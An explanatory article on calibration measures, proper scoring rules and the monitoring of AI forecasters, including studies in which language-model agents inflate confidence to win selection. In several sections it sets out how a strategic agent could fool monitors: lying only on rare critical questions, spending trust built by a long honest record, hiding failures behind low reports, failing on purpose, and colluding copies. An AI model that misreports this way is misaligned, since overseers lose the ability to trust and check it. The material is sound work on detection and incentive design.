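$$\frac{1}{N^2}\left[\Big(\sum_{p_i<q}(p_i-y_i)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{p_i\ge q}(p_i-y_i)\Big)^2\right]$$

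The measure is the average of this over all cutoffs between 0 and 1. It works because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances, so an honest forecaster expects the same error however the events are grouped and gains nothing by moving events between groups. Ordinary measures reward large pools because they also divide by the size of each group. The new measure removes that reward, but it does not penalize pooling. If two events have true probabilities of 25% and 75%, the expected error is 0.094 whether the forecaster reports those numbers or 50% twice.

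The proof assumes that the outcomes are independent and that the forecaster makes every report before seeing any of them. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, August 2026) proves that no measure can be perfectly truthful if the forecaster sees each outcome before making its next report, even when the outcomes are independent. This result requires only that the measure distinguish calibrated reports from miscalibrated ones on a long record.

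The argument begins with $n$ fair coins followed by $n$ certain events. With probability $2^{-n}$, every coin lands tails. The honest record then contains $n$ reports of 50% with no heads, which looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who keeps reporting 50% for the certain events ends up with $n$ events in $2n$ reports, which looks perfectly calibrated. Any measure that distinguishes calibrated records from miscalibrated ones must assign the second record a lower error. A forecaster can therefore lower its expected error by misreporting in this case and being honest in all others. This version assumes that the order of events doesn't affect the measure. The full proof removes the assumption by turning a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one, one event at a time. The expected error must rise at some step, and at that step a false report gives a lower expected error than a true one.

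The two results are compatible because they give the forecaster different information. The 120 events from the coin example show the difference. Here are the errors under the perfectly truthful measure, before division by $N^2$:

| When the forecaster decides | Calls certain events 100% | Calls certain events 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tosses (expected error) | 25 | 125 |
| After seeing 40 heads | 100 | 0 |

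Before the tosses, the forecaster doesn't know whether there will be too many heads or too few, so assigning 50% to events it is sure about is more likely to create a calibration error than to correct one. After seeing 40 heads, it knows the size and direction of the error it needs to correct.

The impossibility matters less than it first seems to. It guarantees the gaming forecaster only a minute gain. With fair coins and 120 events, the guaranteed minimum is less than $10^{-37}$ of the difference in expected error between a calibrated record and a miscalibrated one. Existing measures allow much larger gains, but Gokul and colleagues show how to remove nearly all of the incentive. Their method ignores calibration error below a threshold that luck alone could explain, then adds the Brier score with a small weight:

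$$\max(0,\ \text{calibration error}-\tau)+\lambda\times\text{Brier score}$$

Both $\tau$ and $\lambda$ shrink toward zero as the record grows. For example, the construction allows both to be set to $N^{-0.4}$, which is 0.147 for $N = 120$ events. The honest forecaster's calibration error of 0.083 is then below the threshold, so only the Brier score matters, and the honest forecaster wins by 0.031 to 0.037.

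### What to do with calibration error

A developer who trains a forecasting system to minimise calibration error rewards it for throwing away information. Replacing all the system's reports with their average never increases its error under the usual measures, and often reduces it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since training may favour whatever lowers the error. The Brier score is a much safer training target because it also rewards resolution, although a system may still have reasons outside the score to misreport.

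Calibration error is still useful for diagnosis, as it was for The Weather Channel. A monitor who penalizes it should first allow for luck, or honest agents will sometimes have to misreport to avoid a penalty. The monitor should also record the Brier score and resolution, which both got worse in the coin example as calibration improved.

Monitors can also prevent the forecaster from repairing past errors by collecting a whole batch of reports before revealing any outcomes. This suits independent questions with a common deadline. It works less well for daily forecasts, which would be out of date by the time the batch was complete, or for events that share a cause, such as rain in neighbouring cities, because the perfectly truthful measure relies on independence. With a language model, a monitor can instead ask each question in a new session that contains no earlier reports or outcomes, so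 the model can't tell which errors need repair. But if its developer trains it on calibration error across many sessions, it can still learn to move its reports towards the average, which requires no memory of its record.

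## What if outcomes are few, late or never seen?

The Weather Channel's record contained thousands of forecasts, and the outcomes were known by evening. For a system that forecasts court rulings or drug trials, only a few dozen outcomes may come in each year, some of them long after people have acted on the forecast. Other outcomes are never seen because the forecast persuaded people to drop the project.

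### How many outcomes does a test need?

Suppose an agent often reports a probability $p$, and a monitor wants to know whether the true frequency differs from $p$ by $d$. The monitor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. This takes about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

outcomes. For reports of 50%, the rule gives:

| Gap | Outcomes needed |
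|---|---|
| 20 points | 49 |
| 10 points | 196 |
| 5 points | 784 |
| 1 point | 19,600 |

With 784 outcomes, an honest agent's observed frequency will fall between 46.5% and 53.5% about 95% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm outside that range. If the true frequency is 55%, the observed frequency will exceed 53.5% about 80% of the time, and the monitor will miss the bias about one time in five.

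The rule simplifies a formula in *Sample sizes required*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. The formula uses two distances in standard deviations, which *Statistical primer* lists as 1.960 for the 5% risk and 0.842 for the 80% chance. Their sum is about 2.8, and 2.8² is 7.84. The simplification is less accurate for rare events. If an agent reports 1% and the truth is 2%, the rule gives 776 outcomes, while the full formula gives about 980.

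These numbers apply to one reported value. A monitor who tests ten values separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm from a perfectly calibrated agent, if the tests are independent. Testing each value at 0.5% brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but raises the number of outcomes needed for each value from 784 to about 1,330.

### Checking a growing record

Most monitors will check the results before the 784th outcome arrives. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. Medical researchers met this problem when they repeatedly checked unfinished trials. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, someone who tests accumulating data at the 5% level has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is certain eventually.

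Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a year of daily checks at this level will almost certainly produce a false alarm. This is true if each check uses only that day's data. If each check uses the whole record so far, the medical figures suggest a risk between 37% and 53%, which is still far too high.

A monitor who decides in advance how many times to check the data can use a stricter threshold at each check. For five checks, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* gives a threshold of about 1.6% per check instead of 5%. But monitoring of an AI system usually has no end date, and classical calibration tests are valid only if the evaluation period is fixed in advance (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021, *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*).

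A different kind of test allows a look after every outcome. The monitor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the agent at the odds its reports imply. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give the terms for yes-or-no forecasts. If the agent reports $p$ and the monitor thinks the true probability is $q$, each outcome multiplies the money by

$$\frac{q}{p}\ \text{ if the event occurs,} \qquad \frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if it does not}$$

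If $p$ is correct, the expected multiplier is $p\cdot\frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p} = 1$, so the monitor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of the money *ever* reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm when its money reaches \$20, with a false-alarm risk of at most 5% however long the monitoring continues.

Suppose the agent reports 50% and the monitor suspects 70%. Each event then multiplies the money by 1.4 and each non-event multiplies it by 0.6, so nine events in a row are enough to pass $20 and raise an alarm. If the true probability is 70%, the money reaches $20 after just under 40 forecasts on average, and the chance of an alarm within about 55 forecasts is 80%. The fixed test needs 49 forecasts for the same chance, but the monitor can check the results only once.

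The monitor has to choose $q$ before each outcome, but can learn from earlier ones. Henzi and colleagues estimate how often events have followed each report so far. A monitor who doesn't know the direction of the bias can split a dollar evenly between $q = 0.7$ and $q = 0.3$. The combined bet is still fair, but the winning half has to grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes only a few more forecasts.

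In simulations, Henzi and colleagues' test detected miscalibration less often than the classical test it is meant to replace. They don't think this matters much, because analysts often apply the classical test to huge datasets, where it rejects even acceptable forecasts. The classical test's result also depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts. For one set of forecasts of credit card defaults in Taiwan, reasonable groupings gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, so an analyst could have made the forecasts pass or fail by choosing the grouping.

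Whoever runs a monitor may also want it to ignore trivial errors, which would eventually set off an alarm about almost any forecaster. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) does this by using only bets that would not make money on average under any acceptable probability. In its example, the chance of an upward step may be anything up to 85%. A bet that returns 1.1 times the stake after an upward step and 0.4 times after a downward one then has an expected return of at most 0.995 times the stake, so it can make money on average only if the chance of an upward step is above 85%.

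Farran's monitor detects changes in calibration, so it misses an agent that has misreported in the same way from the start. It also reacts more slowly after a long stable period. Because the change could come at any time, the monitor divides its stake among bets that begin at different forecasts, with less money on later ones. To raise an alarm on its own, the bet that begins at the first forecast must multiply its stake by 40, while the one that begins at the thousandth must multiply its stake by about 20 million. Since winnings compound, the later bet needs four or five times as many equally favourable outcomes, which gives an agent with a long honest record more time to misreport before the alarm.

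### Ten reports among ten thousand

An agent may have no reason to lie about most questions. Suppose it honestly reports 50% on 10,000 routine questions. It also reports 50% on ten critical questions, even though it knows the probability is 90%, because the lower number leads to the decision it wants.

If the 10,010 reports of 50% in the pooled record were calibrated, the expected number of events would be 5,005. The true expected number is 5,009. Chance typically moves the count by about 50, so the lies shift it by only 0.08 standard deviations. No test could detect this shift or the loss of resolution, which is about 0.00016.

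The result is very different when the ten critical reports are tested on their own. The monitor expects five events, but the true expected number is nine. The standard deviation is only 1.6, so the shift is 2.5 standard deviations. An alarm set at nine or more events would catch the agent 74% of the time and falsely accuse an honest agent 1.1% of the time.

This works only if the monitor selects the ten questions before seeing their outcomes, because anyone can find ten events that all occurred among 10,010 honest reports of 50%. The selection also has to be fairly precise. If the monitor can only narrow the critical questions down to a group of 100, the shift falls to 0.8 standard deviations, and with a group of 1,000 it falls to 0.25.

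The monitor therefore needs a feature it can observe in advance, such as the money at stake or whether the agent's developer gains from a particular answer. *Bet on Features* (2026), which deals with forecasts of quantities, ranks the possible requirements from calibration over the pooled record, the weakest, to calibration with respect to every listed feature, the strongest. But a list of features helps only if it includes the one that determines when the agent lies.

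Even perfect sorting won't expose an agent that lies only once.

### Earning trust and spending it

Economists have studied why an adviser might save its lies for a few occasions. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models someone deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser gains credibility by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and Sobel describes when it benefits from exploiting that credibility. In *Honestly Dishonest*'s summary of the model, the adviser is either a "friend" who wants what the listener wants or an "enemy" who wants the opposite. Even an enemy may tell the truth for a while to seem like a friend.

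An enemy would lie when it gains more from the lie than it expects to lose in future trust. Suppose it gains 1 from each trusted report, expects to make 200 more, and has a 30% chance of ending the relationship if it lies. Its expected loss from a lie is then 60, so it would lie to gain 500 but not to gain 10. Most of its reports will therefore be honest, but it will lie in the ones that matter most. As the end of the relationship approaches, it has less to lose, so it will lie for smaller gains.

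Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) observe that in models of this kind, a player typically builds trust first and then destroys it by exploiting it. They study a variation that resembles withholding information. To appear ignorant, a spy with a secret source doesn't act on it at first, and the target becomes less careful. An AI system that pools its forecasts early could benefit in the same way if its users conclude that it knows little.

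Repeatedly building trust and then exploiting it is not always profitable. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models a seller of refurbished phones with a public honesty score. The seller can lie about faulty phones, and buyers take the score at face value. If the score adjusts slowly, the seller can do no better by alternating between honesty and exploitation than by holding its credibility at a single level, because its sales rise in proportion to how often it lies and switching costs nothing. In the paper's simulations, alternating is profitable when demand is seasonal, since the seller can build its score in quiet months and exploit it in busy ones. Alternating would presumably also benefit an adviser whose questions differ greatly in importance.

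Their seller also benefits because some lies never enter the record. Let $u$ be the share of faulty phones it lies about and $\gamma$ the chance that someone detects a lie. Under their updating rule, the score settles where honest disclosures and detected lies balance, at

$$\frac{1-u}{1-u+\gamma u}$$

If each lie has a 20% chance of detection, a seller that lies about half its faulty phones has a score of 83%. Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that the seller gains nothing by managing its score if buyers know the detection rate and correct for it.

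### Outcomes that a low report hides

An agent can also influence which outcomes enter the record. In the delegation game that Arghal and colleagues study, the user must give the agent a task to learn whether it would succeed. An agent that expects to fail can therefore keep the failure out of the record by reporting low confidence so that the user doesn't give it the task.

The same thing happens when people use forecasts to choose projects. Suppose a committee asks an AI system to assess 1,000 proposals. Half have an 80% chance of success and half have a 20% chance, and the committee funds those that the system rates above 50%. The system reports honestly except on 100 good proposals from its developer's competitors, which it rates at 20%.

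The committee funds the 400 projects that the system gave an 80% chance of success and rejects the 600 that it gave 20%. About 320 of the funded projects succeed, so the system's visible record looks well calibrated. About 30% of the rejected projects would have succeeded, but nobody finds out. If the system had exaggerated the chances of bad proposals, the committee would have funded them and seen more fail than forecast. In this setting, a calibration record can therefore expose exaggerated chances, but not understated chances that lead to rejection.

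### Random audits

The committee can fix this by funding some rejected proposals at random. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such audits in a payment scheme. The scheme sets each audit probability before the reports arrive and draws the audits afterwards, including among rejected candidates, so the agent's report can't affect its chance of an audit and the agent doesn't know which cases the monitor will check.

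If the committee funds each rejected proposal with probability 10%, it will audit about 60, of which about 18 will succeed. To estimate the overall success rate, it has to weight each audited outcome by the inverse of its audit probability, so that each one counts for ten proposals. The estimate is then 320 + 180 = 500 successes out of 1,000, which is correct on average. Adding the audited outcomes to the funded projects without weighting them would give 338 successes out of 460, or 73%.

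The price is a noisier estimate. If a proposal would succeed with probability $q$ and the committee audits it with probability $\varepsilon$, its weighted outcome has variance

$$\frac{q}{\varepsilon} - q^2$$

When the audit rate $\varepsilon$ is small, halving it roughly doubles the variance of the estimate. If the committee funded all 600 rejected proposals, the number of successes would typically vary by about 10 around 180. With audits of 10%, the estimate varies by about 41. With audits of 1%, it varies by about 134, which makes it almost useless.

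Even if the committee audited 10% of the rejected proposals, it would miss the misreporting about half the time. If the reports were honest, 60 audits would find 12 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The 18 successes expected with misreporting are only 1.9 standard deviations above that average. By the sample-size rule, the committee would need about 125 audits, or roughly one in five of the rejected proposals.

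Audits are easier when someone can observe the outcome without committing to a course of action. If a coding agent says it probably can't fix a bug, the user can let it try on a copy of the software. But the agent may then fail on purpose to make its report look accurate. A system that assesses projects for funding can't do this, because other people carry out the projects.

### Scoring forecasts that guide decisions

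Selective observation also breaks the guarantee that a strictly proper score rewards honesty. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company runs a *decision market*, in which experts forecast what would happen under each option and earn points for improving on the previous forecast. It then takes the option that looks best and cancels the scores for the other.

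The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert scores zero because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

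In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a strictly proper scoring method exists only if every action always has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, two experts could disagree only about an action that has no chance of being chosen. Any given report would earn both the same expected score, so the score couldn't make reporting their own belief the single best choice for each of them.

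Their solution is to choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of choosing that action. Suppose the company takes the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An honest expert now has only a 5% chance of being scored on solar, but that score is 20 times as large, so the expected gain is again 2/9. The liar expects to gain the same 2/9 on solar but to lose 0.32 on the false forecast about wind, for a net loss of about 0.10.

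The drawbacks are the same as for audits. The company must sometimes make what it believes is the worse investment, and payments become erratic. When the company chooses solar, the honest expert wins or loses about 13 points, depending on whether the investment makes a profit. As the smallest probability of choosing an investment approaches zero, the company's largest possible payment grows without limit. Nobody would accept even a 5% chance of a disastrous action to keep a forecaster honest.

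Chen and colleagues show that a company can avoid the random choice by rewarding a single expert for honestly recommending the best action, but it then doesn't learn the probabilities. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that the random choice is also unnecessary when several people report simultaneously. None of them knows what the others will say, so to each of them any decision still seems possible, even if the decision-maker follows a fixed rule. All of these results assume that the experts care only about their scores and not about which action the decision-maker takes.

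### Forecasts with no outcome yet

Paleka and colleagues note that a test on live questions can take months or years. In that time an agent can make many misleading forecasts, and its developer may replace it before the first outcome is known. Meanwhile, a monitor can still compare the agent's forecasts with one another or with another agent's.

*Consistency checks* test whether an agent's probabilities for related events obey the rules of probability. For example, an agent shouldn't give a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, because the two must add up to 100%. Changing the forecasts to 55% and 45% lowers the combined squared error either way, from 0.41 to 0.405 if the bill passes and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it fails. The check therefore shows that at least one forecast is wrong before the outcome is known, but it doesn't show which one.

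Related questions can also make a lie harder to maintain. Suppose an agent believes that a drug has a 75% chance of succeeding in its trial, an 80% chance of approval if it succeeds and no chance of approval otherwise. The chance of approval is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%. If the agent reports a 20% chance of approval but answers the other questions honestly, the monitor will notice the mismatch. The mismatch doesn't prove intent, because an honest language model may also give inconsistent answers, especially if the monitor asks for them in separate sessions.

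An agent that plans ahead can pass the consistency check by changing its other answers too. It could lower its forecast of the trial's success to 25%, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. The check can't tell this from honest pessimism. But the agent has now lied about an event that resolves sooner, and if it does this for many drugs, trials will succeed three times as often as it forecast. A more careful liar would leave the trial forecast at 75% and lower its forecast of approval after a successful trial to about 27%, which nobody can check until the regulator decides. Consistency checks are therefore most useful when they connect a distant question to several that will resolve soon.

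*Peer prediction* scores an agent against another agent's report instead of an outcome. In one design, a prediction market may close at random after any report, and it pays nearly everyone according to the final forecast. That forecast is used in place of the outcome because the last forecaster has seen all the earlier reports and so should know more than the others.

This can reward honesty. Suppose an agent believes an event has a 60% chance and expects a better-informed forecaster to report either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. If the score is the squared difference between the two reports, where lower is better, the agent expects 0.09 if it reports 60% and 0.18 if it reports 30%. In general, if the other forecaster is honest and knows everything the agent knows, the average of its possible forecasts equals the agent's belief, so the agent gets the best expected score by reporting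 that belief.

The argument fails if the other forecaster lies. If the agent expects that forecaster to report 30% regardless of the evidence, it gets a perfect score by reporting 30% too. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to deviate, but agents can also agree on a false answer. Two copies of the same AI model may tell the same lie without communicating, because they have the same incentives and evidence. Peer prediction can also give a worse score to an honest agent that knows something the final forecaster can't work out from its report, since the agent then scores best by predicting what the less-informed forecaster will say.

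A monitor can limit both problems by choosing a few questions at random after the reports are in, investigating them thoroughly, and scoring the agents against the findings. This has the same drawbacks as any other random audit, and it is possible only where an investigation could find the answer. Nobody can directly observe, for example, what would have happened under a policy that was never adopted.

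## Do scoring rules keep reports honest when reports decide something?

The proof that honest reports minimise the expected Brier score assumes that the agent cares only about its score. But people usually want forecasts to make decisions, and the forecaster may prefer one decision to another. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who is planning an outdoor ceremony. If the local weather forecaster gives a high enough chance of rain, the mayor will rent a banquet hall instead. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback for the booking. Honesty gives the forecaster the best expected score under a proper scoring rule, but the forecaster may still exaggerate the chance of rain to get the kickback.

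### How far an agent will overstate

An agent that misses its own belief by $d$ raises its expected Brier score by $d^2$, whatever the belief is. Let $\eta$ be the weight of the score in the agent's payoff, and let $b$ now stand for the benefit of getting the decision it wants. If the agent can get that decision by overstating its belief by $d$, Zhou and colleagues point out that it gains whenever

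$$b > \eta d^2$$

With $\eta = 1$ and $b = 0.01$, overstating by 5 percentage points adds 0.0025 to the forecaster's expected penalty, and overstating by 10 points adds 0.01. The forecaster therefore gains from any overstatement below 10 points that changes the decision. If the mayor rents the hall when the forecast is 50% or above, the forecaster will say 50% whenever it believes the chance of rain is between 40% and 50%.

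Putting more weight on accuracy reduces overstatement slowly. The largest overstatement that still benefits an agent is $\sqrt{b/\eta}$, so the mayor would have to quadruple the weight to cut this from 10 points to 5, and multiply the weight by 100 to cut it from 10 points to 1. No finite weight makes every agent honest, because the agent gets the whole benefit as soon as the report crosses the threshold, while the scoring rule barely penalizes the first few points of overstatement.

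### Deducting the benefit

Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the expert's benefit from its score. If the kickback is worth 0.01, the mayor pays the forecaster according to a proper score and deducts 0.01 whenever the town rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster is left with only the score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the resulting decision.

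The mayor doesn't have to reveal the threshold in advance and can promise to deduct the benefit of whichever decision follows. As Boutilier explains in the published version of the paper, keeping the threshold secret without a deduction is less effective, because a forecaster who thinks the threshold is probably just above its belief will still exaggerate.

The deduction may leave an expert worse off than saying nothing would. To ensure that the expert takes part, the decision-maker may have to pay it the most that the decision could be worth to the expert. Boutilier therefore recommends consulting experts who have only a small stake in the decision or who want roughly what the decision-maker wants.

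The decision-maker also has to know the size of the benefit. If the mayor's estimate is 0.0025 too low, the remainder still outweighs the penalty for overstatements of up to 5 points. Boutilier proves limits on how far an expert will misreport, and how much harm this does, when the decision-maker knows the benefit only within a range. The harm is limited because a small overstatement changes the decision only when the honest report was close to the threshold, where the decision-maker loses little by choosing wrongly. The score therefore needs to punish errors heavily only near the thresholds that matter most.

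### What language models do under these incentives

Zhou and colleagues tested how language models respond to such incentives. In their main task, six agents each propose an answer to a web search query and state the probability that the answer is relevant. A coordinator passes on the two answers with the highest stated probabilities. The agents run on three open-weight models, with two agents each on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

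Each agent gave its confidence before hearing about any payoffs. The experimenters then asked again under three conditions, keeping the answers and evidence fixed. They used 200 queries and collected 1,200 reports for each condition. The neutral condition served as a baseline because nothing depended on the agent's report.

| What the agent is told it will earn | Average confidence compared with neutral | Eligible agents that cross the selection cutoff |
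|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 0 | 0% |
| A reward for selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same reward plus a Brier-based score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The proper score removed about two-thirds of the exaggeration but prevented fewer than half of the cutoff crossings. The inequality predicts this, since an agent just below the cutoff needs to exaggerate only a little to cross it.

It would be hard to catch an individual agent this way. Even in the neutral condition, the second report differed from the first by an average of 0.185, in either direction. With the selection reward and the proper score, the average difference was only slightly larger, at 0.225. The exaggeration is visible because, over many reports, the changes tend to go in one direction.

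In a second test, the agents could use a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report but didn't recommend one. With the selection reward and the proper score, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 51.6% without the tool. Some of the earlier restraint may have come from poor calculation rather than honesty, although the tool may also have drawn the agents' attention to the payoffs. If calculation was the obstacle, more capable models will probably exaggerate more under the same incentives.

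Deducting the benefit of selection, as Boutilier proposed, worked much better. Only 2.1% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff, and the average gap between the report and the original confidence fell from 0.325 to 0.007. The coordinator chose the same answers as it would have under honest reports on 92.5% of queries, compared with none when it used the proper score alone. But these agents had the tool, so the result shows that they mostly follow incentives when the payoffs are calculated for them. An agent that must calculate the payoffs itself may not realise that exaggeration no longer pays.

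Improving the agents' beliefs does not remove the need to fix their incentives. When Zhou and colleagues had the agents refine their confidence together, the Brier score of the agents' beliefs improved from 0.414 to 0.198. But under a selection reward combined with a proper score, the coordinator chose the answers favoured by those better beliefs on only 2.5% of queries.

### Charging agents for the places they take

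Zhou and colleagues also propose their own mechanism, *audited pivot scoring*, which adds a charge to Boutilier's deduction. It works as follows:

1. Each agent settles on an answer and then reports its confidence in it.
2. The platform selects the answers with the highest confidence and deducts the benefit of selection from the agents that gave them.
3. It charges each selected agent for the places it takes from others, valuing those places by the others' reported confidence.
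4. It audits some answers at random. An audited agent receives a Brier-based score, plus a credit if the platform selected its answer and the answer is relevant. As with the funding committee's audits, the platform weights these payments by the inverse of the audit probability.

Suppose only one place is available and a rival reports 60%. An agent that believes its own answer has a 50% chance of being relevant could take the place by claiming 61%. It would then face a charge of 0.60 and receive an average credit of 0.50, for an expected loss of 0.10. With $\eta = 1$, it would lose another 0.012 through the Brier score. With the Brier deduction alone, it would lose only 0.012. The charge therefore discourages lies that change which agent is selected.

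In the test with the calculation tool, the new mechanism reduced crossings further, to 0.8%. But the coordinator's choices matched those under honest reporting on only 85.5% of queries, compared with 92.5% with the simpler deduction. The agents also chose the report with the highest payoff less often. The new mechanism did better in simulations where a program chose the reports using inaccurate estimates of the payoffs. With moderate errors, 11.2% of reports wrongly changed the selection, compared with 18.6% under the deduction alone.

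Both methods assume that the platform knows what selection is worth to each agent. In the simulations, a 5% error in the assumed benefit reduced the share of correct selections to 46.5% under audited pivot scoring and to about 15% under the deduction alone. If selection is worth 0.2, a 5% error leaves 0.01 of that benefit uncorrected, so with $\eta = 1$ an agent can still gain by overstating by up to 10 points.

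Auditing only some answers also makes the payments erratic. When the platform audited 10% of answers, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high as when it audited every answer in the search task, and 30 times as high in a second task about diagnosing database faults. In just over half of the rounds, the platform audited none of the six agents.

In an experiment, the platform sets the reward for selection and can easily deduct it. For a deployed system, the benefit is whatever training has led the system to pursue, and the developer may not know how strongly the system pursues it. Zhou and colleagues exclude benefits that the platform can't observe or control, so their guarantee would not cover, for example, a system whose developer profits when users follow its forecasts.

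### A higher bar instead of a deduction

An overseer that can't charge the agent can still change its rule for approving reports. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an AI agent that asks for permission to act without human review and reports its probability of success. Training rewards the agent for accuracy, through a proper score, and for getting approval. The overseer controls only the approval rule.

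Suppose the overseer gains 3 if an approved action succeeds, loses 7 if it fails, and gets 0 if it refuses. Approving an action with success probability $p$ is worth $3p - 7(1-p) = 10p - 7$ on average, so the overseer breaks even at 70%. Suppose also that $b/\eta$, the ratio of the value of approval to the weight on accuracy, is 0.01. If the overseer approves every report of at least 70%, agents with a true chance between 60% and 70% will claim 70%, and the overseer will lose on average by approving their actions.

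Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to raise the bar to the *reserve report*. This is the report at which an agent exactly at the break-even point would lose as much accuracy score by exaggerating as it would gain from approval. For the Brier score, the reserve $r_0$ satisfies

$$(r_0 - 0.7)^2 = 0.01, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_0 = 0.7 + \sqrt{0.01} = 0.8$$

With the bar at 80%, agents respond like this:

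| Agent's belief | Cost of claiming 80%, relative to accuracy weight | Report | Overseer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.0225 | 65% | Refuse |
| 72% | 0.0064 | 80% | Approve |
| 78% | 0.0004 | 80% | Approve |
| 90% | not needed | 90% | Approve |

The overseer approves exactly the agents it would approve if it could see their beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a reserve also works for other strictly proper scores, though at a different value, as long as approval isn't worth too much to the agent. The overseer doesn't need to know how common good and bad agents are.

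The record will nevertheless look overconfident. Every agent with a belief from 70% to 80% reports 80%. If their beliefs are correct and evenly spread over that range, they succeed only 75% of the time. Reports between 70% and 80% also disappear, much as forecasts of 50% nearly disappeared from The Weather Channel's eight-day forecasts. By the earlier sample-size rule, a monitor would need about 500 outcomes to detect the 5-point gap, and might then conclude that the overseer is too trusting. But if the overseer raised the threshold to 85%, agents with beliefs above 75% would report 85%, and the overseer would wrongly refuse agents with beliefs between 70% and 75%.

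Lovén and Tarkoma call a report calibrated if it equals the agent's own probability, which is closer to what Murphy called consistency than to what meteorologists mean by calibration. An honest agent with mistaken beliefs is calibrated only in Lovén and Tarkoma's sense, while an agent that pools in the right proportions is calibrated only in the meteorologists' sense. Lovén and Tarkoma state that their results don't concern the long-run frequencies behind a series of forecasts, so the 75% above follows from their model only if the agents' beliefs are correct.

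They also prove that an overseer who controls only the approval rule can't have both honest reports and correct approvals. If the overseer approved each request with a probability equal to the reported chance of success, nearly every agent would overstate by the same half a percentage point, which the overseer could subtract. But it would also approve about 30% of the requests from agents with a 30% chance of success. To separate good agents from bad ones, the approval rate has to rise steeply at some point, and agents just below that point will exaggerate. In this example, the overseer could raise the rate steadily from 0% at a report of 75% to 100% at a report of 80%, but any gentler slope would cause mistakes.

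The overseer has to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If the true ratio is 0.04 instead of 0.01, agents will overstate by up to 20 points, and a bar of 80% that was meant to admit only those above 70% will admit everyone above 60%. If the ratio is more than 0.09, no bar can keep out everyone below 70%, because even an agent at 70% would claim 100%. The overseer can then make overstating less rewarding by approving only some of the claims of 100%. With a ratio of 0.25, approving 36% of them restores the 70% cutoff but refuses almost two-thirds of the requests the overseer would like to approve. A developer can avoid this problem by giving accuracy more weight in training.

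Overstatement is harmless here only if nobody else uses the number. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a doctor who reads a triage score and acts on the score itself rather than on whether someone approved it. Averaging several agents' reports doesn't correct the error, because they all err in the same direction. The model covers only a single interaction, so it doesn't show what would happen if the overseer could later punish an agent for a poor record.

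### Contests with one winner

A prize for the best forecaster is another benefit that depends on the report. Suppose two contestants forecast a single event that has a 90% chance of going one way. The first knows this, and the second believes the chance is 50%. If both report honestly, the second wins only when the unlikely outcome occurs, 10% of the time. If the second instead reports 0% or 100% at random, it wins half the time against an honest opponent. The first contestant then does best by exaggerating too, from 90% to 100%. If ties are settled at random, the second now wins 30% of the time, three times as often as with honest reports, even though its expected Brier score has worsened from 0.25 to 0.5.

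The incentive also affects very good forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed with 30 others on five numerical questions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly. Distorting the report on the most favorable question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two reports raised it to 17.3%. These are the best results from many simulated distortions, so the true gains are probably slightly smaller. With more than about ten questions, the incentive to distort any one of them was much weaker.

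*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that having many questions doesn't always make contestants honest, although results like the previous one support the common belief that it does. The paper studies "Simple Max", the usual rule under which the highest total score wins. In its example, one contestant knows which way each event is likely to go, and the others know nothing and say 50%. When the likely outcome has a 90% chance, the informed contestant does better to report 70% than 90%, even with arbitrarily many events.

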